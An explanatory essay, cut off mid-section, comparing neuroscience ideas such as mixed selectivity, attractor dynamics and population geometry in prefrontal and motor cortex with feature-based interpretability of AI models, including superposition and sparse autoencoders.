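# Mixed selectivity and neural population dynamics: what they teach about reading AI models through features

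## Two ways to describe what a network computes

Mixed selectivity is the response of a single neuron to a combination of variables, such as a colour and the task in which an animal sees it. Neural population dynamics is the way the joint activity of many neurons changes over time. Both ideas come from neuroscience, where they became popular because cells in many areas of the brain did not fit simple labels such as "detects red" or "moves the arm left". Many neuroscientists responded by describing the geometry of a whole population's activity and how that activity changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside, later had similar difficulty labelling artificial neurons. Many of them instead broke a model's activity into features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents, usually along a single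 direction each.

A very small circuit can show the difference. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, use a standard model of choosing between two options, in which two pools of neurons each excite themselves and inhibit the other. Suppose each pool is a single neuron, with activities x₁ and x₂. We can describe the circuit by its parts, where neuron 1 stands for "left", neuron 2 stands for "right", and each excites itself and inhibits the other. We can also describe the circuit's state at any moment as a point on a plane, with x₁ along one axis and x₂ along the other. Making a choice then means that the point moves from the middle of the plane towards one of two corners.

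### Features and their connections

The two neurons in the circuit are easy to label, but neurons in a large language model are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the unit of description in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. They define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The definition allows curved shapes, but most methods look for straight directions. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron. In the two-neuron circuit, the direction (1, −1) represents the choice, since x₁ − x₂ is positive for left and negative for right.

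The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a general claim. A network represents a concept as a direction φ; the projection φᵀh of the activity h onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present; and adding some multiple of φ to the activity changes the model's behaviour to match. In its strong form the hypothesis covers everything the network represents, so that

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

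where the strengths α change with the input and the directions do not. The weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and several counterexamples to the strong one, among them features spread over interacting subspaces. They also warn against reading too much into a success. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests (steering means changing activity along a chosen direction or path to see how the output changes). The direction plainly matters for refusal, but the model may represent refusal in other ways as well.

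The sum above can have more terms than the network has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents the extra features by letting their directions overlap. For example, three directions fit into a plane if they are 120 degrees apart, but a feature of strength 1 along one of them then reads as −½ along each of the others. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, and this interference stays small while few features are active at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, though these can also arise without it.

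Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, suit this kind of description because of how they pass information along. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions, and h′ is the stream after attention has added its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. At any layer, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Nothing in this arrangement makes the stream's individual neuron axes special, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them.

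A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for the directions without being given any labels. Its encoder turns the activity h into a long list z of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction of its own, an atom, and adds up the results to give Dz, where D is the dictionary of all atoms. The dictionary usually has several times as many atoms as the activity has dimensions. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of activity, of

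‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of all the strengths and multiplies the sum by λ. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild the activity with every atom active at once, which would explain nothing. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active atoms, but a count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Penalising sizes instead means that smaller strengths combined with longer atoms would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of every atom at 1. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a single atom matches the activity exactly, with true strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 rather than at a (provided a is larger than λ/2). Newer variants avoid this shrinkage. For example, the top-k autoencoder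 drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

The objective is an average over separate snapshots of activity, so their order doesn't affect it. Shuffling recordings of a model's activity on a million tokens would change neither the loss nor the best dictionary. Researchers study how one state leads to another in a later step, by tracing how features influence one another and drawing the result as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features or model components and whose edges show the flow of information. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to summarise as a circuit.

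### A point moving through a state space

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, start from the movement. They treat a population of N neurons as a dynamical system,

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the list of N firing rates, u is the input from outside, and f is the rule that gives the speed and direction of change for every state, which depends on the wiring and the properties of the cells. The space of all possible x is the state space, another name for activation space. Vyas and colleagues introduce these ideas with a pendulum. Its position and velocity together determine where it will go next, so one can draw an arrow at every point of a position–velocity plane and follow the arrows to trace a path, called a trajectory. A tap with a finger is an input that knocks the pendulum onto a different trajectory, and the pendulum then follows the arrows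 from there. They propose that neural populations compute in this way, with inputs that set or push the state and internal dynamics that carry it to a useful place.

For the two-neuron circuit it is possible to write the whole rule down. One simple version is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + S(x₁ − x₂ + u)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + S(x₂ − x₁ − u)

where u is the evidence for "left" and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−4z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each neuron's activity decays unless something drives it, and its rival's activity counts against it. Because S(z) + S(−z) = 1, adding the two equations shows that x₁ + x₂ always settles at 1. Subtracting them leaves a single equation for the difference c = x₁ − x₂:

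dc/dt = −c + tanh(2(c + u))

A fixed point is a state at which nothing changes (dx/dt = 0). Without input, the system has three. Two are at the corners of the plane, "left" and "right", where c ≈ 0.96 and c ≈ −0.96. These are attractors, which means that the system's own dynamics move it towards them from nearby states. At the third, c = 0 and both neurons are at ½. Any small imbalance between them grows, but their sum still returns to 1 after a disturbance. A fixed point that is stable in one direction and unstable in another is called a saddle point.

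Suppose the circuit has settled on "right" and evidence for "left" arrives. If u stays below about 0.27, the state shifts a little and returns once the evidence stops. Above that value, the "right" attractor disappears. If the evidence lasts long enough for the state to cross c = 0, the state stays on the left after the evidence stops. The shape of one curve explains why the circuit filters out weak evidence, settles on one choice and keeps that choice without further input.

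Vyas and colleagues describe a similar result in mice, from an experiment by Inagaki and colleagues (2019) on the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. While a mouse waited to respond, the population activity moved towards one of several stable points, which corresponded to different movement directions. The experimenters then disturbed the activity with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The stable points were robust to the disturbance, but occasionally the activity moved to a different one and the mouse made the wrong movement. These errors are the best evidence for attractors here because they link the population's final state to the mouse's movement.

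Fixed points can also form a continuous line, called a line attractor. The state stays wherever along the line the last input left it, so the line can store a running total. If the line closes on itself, it is a ring attractor, which is suited to storing an angle. A flat part of state space, such as a line or a plane, is a subspace (strictly, only if it passes through the origin). A ring is a manifold, a low-dimensional shape that may bend. Every readout also has a null space, the directions in which the state can change without changing the readout. A cell that received x₁ + x₂ from the small circuit would get 1 after either choice, so the choice lies entirely in that cell's null space.

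"Low-dimensional" can mean two things. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) distinguish a manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point on it, from its linear dimension, the number of straight axes needed to contain it. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one. Its linear dimension is at least two, and can be very high if many neurons each respond to a different narrow range of angles. Vyas and colleagues report that in many brain areas ten or twenty linear dimensions capture about 95 per cent of the variance of a hundred recorded neurons. Part of that simplicity may come from the experiments, since laboratory tasks often have few dimensions themselves, as Ebitz and Hayden observe. The method of analysis also matters. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, stresses that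 researchers estimate manifolds after the fact and that the flat planes in the usual illustrations are probably simplifications.

Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step, so they fit the equation of a dynamical system directly. Transformers fit it less well. Updates to the residual stream have a similar form, with the new state equal to the old state plus a change, and one can trace a trajectory over layers. But each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and a fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next. The weights do repeat from token to token, but attention also uses information from earlier positions, so the vector at the current position is only part of the state.

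### From single cells to populations

Neuroscience began by listing what each neuron responds to. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) recount in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that the neuron doctrine treated the single neuron as the functional unit of the nervous system. A neuron's job was defined by its receptive field, the feature of the sensory world that activates it. This approach worked very well in the early visual cortex. It ran into trouble in motor cortex because neurons there correlated with both the path of the arm and the force of the muscles, and the correlations were not stable. It also had trouble in the prefrontal cortex. According to Langdon and colleagues, only 5 to 10 per cent of neurons there maintain the steady activity that classical models predict during a memory delay.

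The idea that neurons work in groups is old. Ebitz and Hayden trace it to Donald Hebb's cell assemblies of 1949 and to the population vectors with which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues described motor cortex in the 1980s. For them, the new part is a shared set of concepts (state spaces, manifolds, subspaces, dynamics). Better recording technology encouraged these concepts, but some researchers have applied them without it. Mixed selectivity is part of the same change. It is linear if the effects of the variables on a neuron add up and nonlinear if they do not, and this difference greatly affects what other cells can read out. Vaccari and colleagues still treat single neurons as the parts that do the computing. They also warn that a neuron that seems to respond to only one thing may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested on enough variables, a warning that applies to any list of labels.

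*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares neuroscience's move from neurons to populations with a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic that turned from individual artificial neurons to groups of them. The comparison is only partly right, because although a sparse autoencoder takes the activity of the whole population as input, the result is again a list of items with a label each, much like the list that single-cell physiologists used to draw up.

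### Circuits or spaces

In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named the two styles of explanation Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. The first is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between specific nerve cells, and the second after John Hopfield, whose networks of the 1980s stored memories as attractors. Both views accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which comes first in an explanation of thought. A Sherringtonian explains a decision by specific neurons and their connections. A Hopfieldian explains it by a representational space and the movement through it, and uses the wiring only to explain how the space comes about.

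Their example is a monkey that watches a cloud of moving dots and reports the main direction with its eyes. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area signal motion, neurons in a second area (the lateral intraparietal area) add up those signals, and the eyes move when the total reaches a threshold. In the Hopfieldian account, the population's state moves through a space with one axis for motion and another for choice. This account fits better with the finding that many neurons in the second area do not add up evidence individually, although their combined activity does.

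Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldians for two main reasons. First, if every behavior needed a dedicated circuit, the number of circuits would grow without limit, since waving for help and waving hello would each need one. Second, one can redescribe any circuit as movement through a space, while some systems that move through a space may have no useful cell-by-cell description. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because being able to describe every system this way does not explain how any of them works. Langdon and colleagues object that a manifold on its own only describes activity and cannot be used to predict what will happen if an experimenter cuts a connection. Cells with sharp individual tuning, such as the grid cells that map an animal's location, are also a problem for the Hopfieldian view. Barack and Krakauer reply that such cells matter to an explanation because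 of the population around them.

Langdon and colleagues hold that the two approaches are inseparable, and for linear networks they can show it exactly. Take a small circuit with a few nodes s and connections A, so that ds/dt = As. Now spread it over a large population y = Qs, where each column q of Q is a direction in the large space and the columns are at right angles and of length 1. Then s = Qᵀy, and therefore

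dy/dt = QAQᵀy

The large network has the connection matrix QAQᵀ. Each connection Aᵢⱼ between two nodes of the small circuit becomes a term Aᵢⱼqᵢqⱼᵀ in this matrix, a pattern spread over all the neurons, through which activity along direction qⱼ drives activity along direction qᵢ. Any single neuron responds to a mixture of the nodes and looks messy, but the circuit still exists as connections between directions rather than between cells, and it produces the movement through the subspace. The proof covers only the linear case, and whether brains and large nonlinear networks contain small circuits like this is an open question.

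Recent work on trained recurrent networks supports the same conclusion. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained small networks, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, on tasks such as averaging groups of noisy signals over time. The correlation between the ideal input–output map and the weights among the hidden neurons was only 0.24. When they instead summed all the multi-step paths from each input through the hidden neurons to each output, the correlation rose to 0.99. For a multiplication task, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.92. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the paths, because hidden neurons come in no particular order and their weights had no reason to resemble an input–output map. Still, the result shows that a recurrent network's wiring can reveal its function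 when one traces the paths through it over time.

A 2023 debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, left open whether the circuit and state-space views would merge, the state-space view would absorb the circuit view, or the two would permanently divide the labour. The speakers included Barack, Krakauer and Engel.

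Features can fit either description. A direction across a whole population is Hopfieldian, and *Multilevel Interpretability* classes representation engineering, which reads and steers concepts as directions, as inspired by the Hopfieldian view. A graph of features that excite and suppress one another has a Sherringtonian form. In the formula QAQᵀ, the columns of Q are the features and A holds their interactions, so a list of features without A gives the terms for describing the computation but not the computation itself.

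### Three questions for any network

How much such a list misses depends on the network, and three questions help determine it. The first is what the unit of description was: a neuron, a direction, a subspace, a manifold, a trajectory, or the rule f behind the trajectory. The second is whether anyone tested that unit by intervention. Such tests matter because researchers can often decode variables that the network never uses, and because two analyses of the same activity can lead to contradictory conclusions. Langdon and colleagues cite a trained network for which two methods led to contradictory conclusions about how it represented irrelevant stimuli; only one held up when researchers perturbed the network. The third question is what a list of features would have kept and what it would have lost.

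In the two-neuron circuit, the unit is the difference c together with the equation that governs it, and the test is to push c and watch whether it returns. A list of features would include the direction (1, −1) and its strength at each moment. It would leave out the threshold at 0.27, so it would not explain why one push changes the circuit's choice and a slightly weaker one does not.

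## Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps an animal hold information in mind and follow rules that change. Many cells there have mixed selectivity, and neighbouring cells often respond to quite different mixtures of variables. In the Zuckerman Institute press release *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Stefano Fusi, a theorist at Columbia University, recalls that neuroscientists spent decades studying one neuron at a time and discarding those they could not understand. Fusi and others have since argued that the mixtures are useful because they let other cells read many more things out of the same population.

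### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose one neuron responds to colour, with activity a = 1 for blue and a = 0 for green, and another responds to shape, with b = 1 for a diamond and b = 0 for a square. Both have pure selectivity, which means each responds to only one variable. A downstream cell computes the sum w₁a + w₂b and outputs "yes" if it is above a threshold θ, and "no" otherwise. A rule assigns yes or no to each of the four combinations of colour and shape, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With the right weights and threshold, the downstream cell can implement 14 of them, such as "blue", "blue and diamond" or "anything but a green square".

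The cell cannot compute exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one of a and b is 1, or its opposite. Exclusive-or requires a no for a green square, whose sum is 0, so θ cannot be negative. It also requires a yes when only a or only b is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be above θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is above 2θ, which is at least θ, so the cell wrongly outputs yes for a blue diamond.

A neuron with linear mixed selectivity, say with activity 2a + 3b, would not help, since any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b. A neuron that fires only for blue diamonds does help. Its activity is the product ab, so its mixing is nonlinear, and the sum a + b − 2ab gives the right answer every time:

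| Stimulus | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three neurons together allow all 16 rules. If f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ are the answers (0 or 1) that a rule gives for the four rows of the table, then

f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)a + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)b + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)ab

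reproduces them exactly, and the constant f₀₀ only shifts the threshold. In activity space, the two pure neurons put the four stimuli at the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The third neuron lifts one corner off the plane. The four points then form a tetrahedron, which a plane can divide in any way one likes.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that neurons responding linearly to V variables spread the combinations over only V axes, or ten in this case. Nonlinear neurons can spread them over as many as 1,023, but only if their nonlinear terms differ. If every neuron had the same nonlinear term, adding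 more neurons would not add axes.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

Mattia Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this kind of expansion in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four objects and then, after a short delay, one of the other three. A memory test followed a second delay. In blocks of recognition trials, the monkey saw a second sequence of two objects and had to release a bar if it matched the first sequence. In blocks of recall trials, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions. Many neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. For example, one responded mostly when object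 A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The usual test of selectivity can miss information in neurons like this, because it compares a neuron's average activity in one task with its average in the other. Rigotti and colleagues added noise that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a linear decoder, a readout like the downstream cell above, on some trials and found that it could still tell the two tasks apart on others. Its accuracy rose from chance during the trial towards the accuracy for the intact population, which peaked near 100 per cent.

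The growing number of conditions helps to explain the rise. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, so if every neuron has the same average in both tasks, the readout does too. It must therefore get at least one condition wrong, even without noise. Before the first object appears there are only two conditions, so one wrong condition means an accuracy of 50 per cent. After the second object there are 24, and one wrong condition lowers accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

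The researchers measured dimensionality by estimating how many ways of assigning yes or no to the 24 conditions a linear readout could learn. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, such assignments. If a readout could learn N of them, the dimensionality was log₂N, so the maximum was 24. During the delay after the second object, dimensionality rose towards this maximum as they included more neurons. To go beyond the 237 recorded neurons, they made extra ones by swapping the objects' names in the recordings, for instance by treating a neuron's response to A as its response to B. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave a dimensionality below 8. This fits a simple count of axes. Telling four objects apart takes three axes, so the two objects and the task take 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. With eight dimensions, a readout could learn only 2⁸ = 256 of the assignments. Neurons that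 each responded to just one condition would also have produced a high dimensionality, but the recorded neurons responded to too many conditions for this to be the explanation.

The dimensionality of neural activity was related to the monkeys' performance in the recall task, which has 12 conditions. For the 121 neurons with enough error trials, dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkey was right and significantly lower when it was wrong. A decoder could identify both objects equally well in either case, so the monkeys' errors did not come from forgetting what they had seen. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. A list of features with directions only for the first object and the second object would therefore not distinguish correct trials from error trials.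 The list would also need entries for combinations of objects.

This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not manipulate the nonlinear part of the activity to see whether errors followed. They suggest that the collapse may come from inputs unrelated to the task, to which nonlinear neurons are especially sensitive. If so, a passing distraction could cause both the collapse and the mistake. Kaufman and colleagues call for causal experiments on this point.

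Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) did not find the same link to errors in a later study, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*. They recorded 404 prefrontal neurons and 654 neurons in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, while two monkeys judged whether two white squares appeared in the same place. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its preference for certain places changed between the first square and the second. Only 8.7 per cent of the prefrontal neurons and 4.4 per cent of the parietal ones qualified, and nonlinear mixing was about as strong on error trials as on correct ones. The parietal figure is no higher than expected by chance, because the statistical test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Both percentages cover only neurons that mix a square's place with its order, so they exclude other mixtures. Still, they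 suggest that a fairly simple memory task may need little nonlinear mixing.

### Separating conditions and generalising across them

High dimensionality can limit generalisation. A decoder trained to tell blue from green among diamonds should ideally also work among squares, but in a random high-dimensional code it usually does not. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measure both sides of this trade-off in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Cross-condition generalisation is a decoder's accuracy on conditions absent from its training. They call a variable abstract if its decoder generalises better than it would if the conditions were at random positions in activity space.

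The three-neuron example shows the trade-off if we let the third neuron's activity be g·ab, where g sets how strongly it responds. At g = 0 the four stimuli form a flat square, so colour and shape generalise perfectly but exclusive-or cannot be read out. For any g above 0, a + b − (2/g)(g·ab) computes exclusive-or, but it also multiplies noise in the third neuron by 2/g, so a very small g is of little use.

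A colour decoder trained only on diamonds has to separate (0, 1, 0) for green from (1, 1, g) for blue. The best dividing plane lies halfway between these two states, so the decoder classifies a stimulus as blue when a + g²ab is greater than (1 + g²)/2. The third neuron is silent for squares, so this sum is 1 for blue squares and 0 for green ones. The decoder therefore works on squares only if 1 is greater than (1 + g²)/2, which means g < 1. At g = ½, the code supports both exclusive-or and generalisation. At g = 2, exclusive-or is less sensitive to noise, but the decoder mistakes blue squares for green ones.

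Bernardi and colleagues found a compromise of this sort in the brain. They recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in two prefrontal areas and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. For each of four images, the monkeys had to learn whether to release a button or keep holding it, and whether a correct response would earn a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, all these associations changed without warning, and later they changed back. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one image, they did better than chance on the other images the first time each reappeared. They had evidently learned two contexts, each with its own set of associations.

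Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two equal groups. Just before an image appeared, decoders could read most of the 35 divisions from all three areas, but very few of the divisions were abstract. The current context was abstract in all three areas, and so was whether the previous trial had brought a reward. The recorded activity resembled a distorted box. A perfect box, with one axis for each of the main variables, would have generalised equally well but would have had a clearly lower shattering dimensionality.

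The geometry also changed within each trial. Shortly after the image appeared, a decoder could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but generalisation had fallen to chance. If we listed "context" as a feature because a decoder can find it, we would miss this change.

On error trials, generalisation for context was significantly worse in all three areas, while ordinary decoding was not. This contrast is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex generalisation fell by 0.069 on average and decoding by 0.063. The drop in decoding was non-significant only because its estimate was more uncertain.

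### How the geometry changes with learning

How well an animal knows a task may affect how far its prefrontal cortex favours separation over generalisation. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two monkeys, starting with their first session on an exclusive-or rule. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus, then a square or a diamond. They received a reward when blue preceded a square or green preceded a diamond, but not for the other two combinations, so a + b − 2ab gives the reward exactly. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still. The researchers could tell that the monkeys were learning because, on trials that would bring no reward, they increasingly looked away early.

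The first experiment yielded 376 neurons. The researchers moved the electrodes before every session, so each stage of learning has its own sample of cells. For each neuron they fitted the equation

r = β₁·colour + β₂·shape + β₃·XOR + error

where r is the firing rate and XOR stands for exclusive-or. Each neuron then becomes a point with the coordinates (β₁, β₂, β₃). Random mixing would produce a round cloud of points. If the neurons carried only what the task requires, the cloud would shrink to a line along the third axis, because exclusive-or alone predicts the reward.

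In the first quarter of training, the cloud was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. By the last quarter, it had moved significantly towards the line. Decoding became less accurate for colour, shape and the shape's width, which was never relevant to the reward, but did not change for exclusive-or. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the largest axis rose from 47 to 58 per cent. Small artificial networks, which received colour, shape and their exclusive-or as separate inputs, showed a similar contrast. They developed random mixing when training did not penalise high activity, and selectivity for exclusive-or alone when it did.

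Because the late exclusive-or signal might just be the anticipation of a reward, the researchers added two new colours in a second experiment, pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as blue and green. They examined the activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. At first, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between pink and khaki (−0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other pair. Decoding within each pair was equally good throughout, so learning changed how the population arranged this information.

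These results seem to contradict those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found high dimensionality in monkeys that already knew their task. Wójcik and colleagues think that training explains the difference. Many earlier studies taught monkeys a task piece by piece, or switched between tasks in blocks, so that information went in and out of use. Wójcik's two monkeys met the whole task on the first day and followed a single rule throughout. This explanation is plausible, though the study did not compare the two kinds of training directly. The researchers also found a similar shift in older recordings from four other monkeys, made before and after they learned a matching task. The time scale may matter too, since Dang and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex grew within a single session, as their monkeys learned where the squares were likely to appear that day.

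Whether a neuron's selectivity counts as mixed depends on the variables we choose. A neuron that responds to the exclusive-or of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those variables, but pure selectivity for expected reward. Kaufman and colleagues make the same point about a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward, since it might simply be responding to the value of an action. The dimensionality of the population does not depend on the choice of variables. For a well-trained monkey, a short list of features with one direction for exclusive-or would describe the population fairly well. Early in training, a short list would do badly, because the population separates many groupings of the stimuli about equally well and we would have no reason to prefer a few of them.

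### Cells that fall into categories

The benefits of nonlinear mixing depend on neurons differing from one another, but some researchers have found that frontal neurons fall into groups. In a table of activity with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition, the columns give the geometry discussed so far, and the rows show whether certain neurons respond alike. Kaufman and colleagues call a population categorical if the rows form clusters and category-free if they do not.

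The best-known evidence for categories comes from Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area above the eyes, in rats that had to combine sensory evidence with reward size. The neurons formed discrete groups that matched the variables in a model of the decision, such as confidence, reward size and overall value. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, carried a sustained signal for overall value. This is stronger evidence than clusters alone, because Hirokawa and colleagues defined these cells by their connections, independently of their responses. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports a similar result in monkeys, with separate groups of neurons for the value of each offer, the choice,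 and the value of the chosen option.

However, a cluster of neurons can carry information about more than one variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe another study of the rat orbitofrontal cortex, in which the neurons clustered clearly but a decoder could read every variable from every cluster.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same method to analyse about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, the choice, the outcome and the movement of the whiskers. Within individual regions, they found clusters of neurons with similar responses only in a few primary sensory areas. Dimensionality measured by principal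 components (the straight axes that capture the most variance) rose from sensory areas to cognitive ones. Clustering helps explain this rise, because neurons that respond identically share a single axis.

Shattering dimensionality, by contrast, was above 90 per cent of its maximum in every area. The two measures can disagree because principal component analysis ranks axes by their variance, while a readout can use an axis with very little variance if it also has little noise, as with a small g in the example above. There is no single definition of dimensionality, as The Transmitter has pointed out in the wider dispute over how low-dimensional brain activity is. When the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, its title had changed from "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable", which matches the shattering result better.

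The 43 regions include parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, so these results conflict with the categories that Hirokawa and colleagues found there in rats, though the species, task and method all differed. Posani and colleagues' model also explained only about 16 per cent of the variance in a typical neuron's activity, and clusters could exist in the remainder. In favour of the mouse results, Liam Paninski, one of the study's senior researchers, argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that a single electrode can overlook quiet cells that respond to many things. Fusi and colleagues accept that neurons might be more selective in emotional, real-world situations.

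Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) reported clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks, whether the information is sensory or a plan of action. If this holds up, these neurons would form a category defined by their computation rather than by the information they process, so a label such as "colour" or "choice" would be wrong for them.

### Why nonlinear mixing is not superposition

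A mixed prefrontal neuron looks a lot like a polysemantic neuron in an AI model, and it is tempting to explain both by superposition. But superposition and nonlinear mixing do nearly opposite things. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, features with strengths α₁, α₂ and α₃ give the two neurons the activities

x₁ = α₁ − ½α₂ − ½α₃

x₂ = (√3/2)(α₂ − α₃)

Both neurons respond to more than one feature, but the effects add up, so the mixing is linear. If α₁ is colour and α₂ is shape, a linear readout of x₁ and x₂ is still only a weighted sum of colour and shape, so it cannot compute exclusive-or.

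Superposition fits existing features into fewer axes than there are features. Nonlinear mixing adds axes for combinations that a readout could not otherwise use. In the memory task, the objects and the task needed only seven axes, and there were 237 neurons to provide them, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the population mixed these variables. (The same neurons surely represent many things outside the experiment, and superposition could still play a part there.)

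The difference matters when breaking activity down into features. If the mixing comes from superposition, it makes sense to undo it and recover the separate strengths, as a sparse autoencoder tries to do. If the mixing is nonlinear, recovering only colour and shape would discard the term ab, on which the readout of exclusive-or depends. A dictionary could include an atom for ab, but in the memory task it might end up with 24 atoms, one for each condition. Such a list would preserve every distinction between the conditions but would not show that twelve belong to the same task, or that six begin with the same object.

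In principle, one can tell the two apart by changing two properties separately and then together. If the mixing is purely linear, the joint effect on a neuron equals the sum of the separate effects. But many artificial neurons cannot have negative activity, and this cut-off alone can stop the effects from adding up, even if the network doesn't use the combination. A stronger test is to remove the interaction from the population's activity, leave the separate effects in place, and check whether the network's answers change.

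## Rotating activity in the motor cortex

The prefrontal studies mostly treated each condition as a point in activity space and compared their positions. Researchers studying the motor cortex, which helps control voluntary movement, have paid more attention to how the point moves, because individual cells there have no stable relation to any one property of a movement.

Most older theories assumed that motor cortex cells represent movement parameters, so that the firing rate of neuron n at time t would be

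rₙ(t) = fₙ(hand velocity, target position, muscle force, …)

Researchers never agreed on which parameters motor cortex cells encode. During a single reach, a typical cell's firing rate rises and falls several times, in a pattern unlike its neighbour's. Many cells also reverse their preferences between preparation and movement. For example, a cell may fire most while a monkey prepares to reach left, then fire most during reaches to the right. Averaged over cells, the correlation between the two preferences is close to zero.

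The alternative is that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, dr/dt = f(r) + u, whose function is to produce movement rather than represent it. Individual cells would then correlate with movement parameters only incidentally. This idea was in the literature by 1992 but was hard to test without recordings from whole populations of neurons (Simons Foundation, 2020). In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the population's state rotates briefly during a reach, from a starting point that depends on the monkey's preparation. They also found rotation in a swimming leech and a walking monkey, but it was more surprising in a reach, which isn't rhythmic like swimming or walking.

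### Why a rotation looks confusing in single cells

Suppose the state turns around a circle in a plane with axes x₁ and x₂:

x₁ = A cos(ωt + φ)

x₂ = A sin(ωt + φ)

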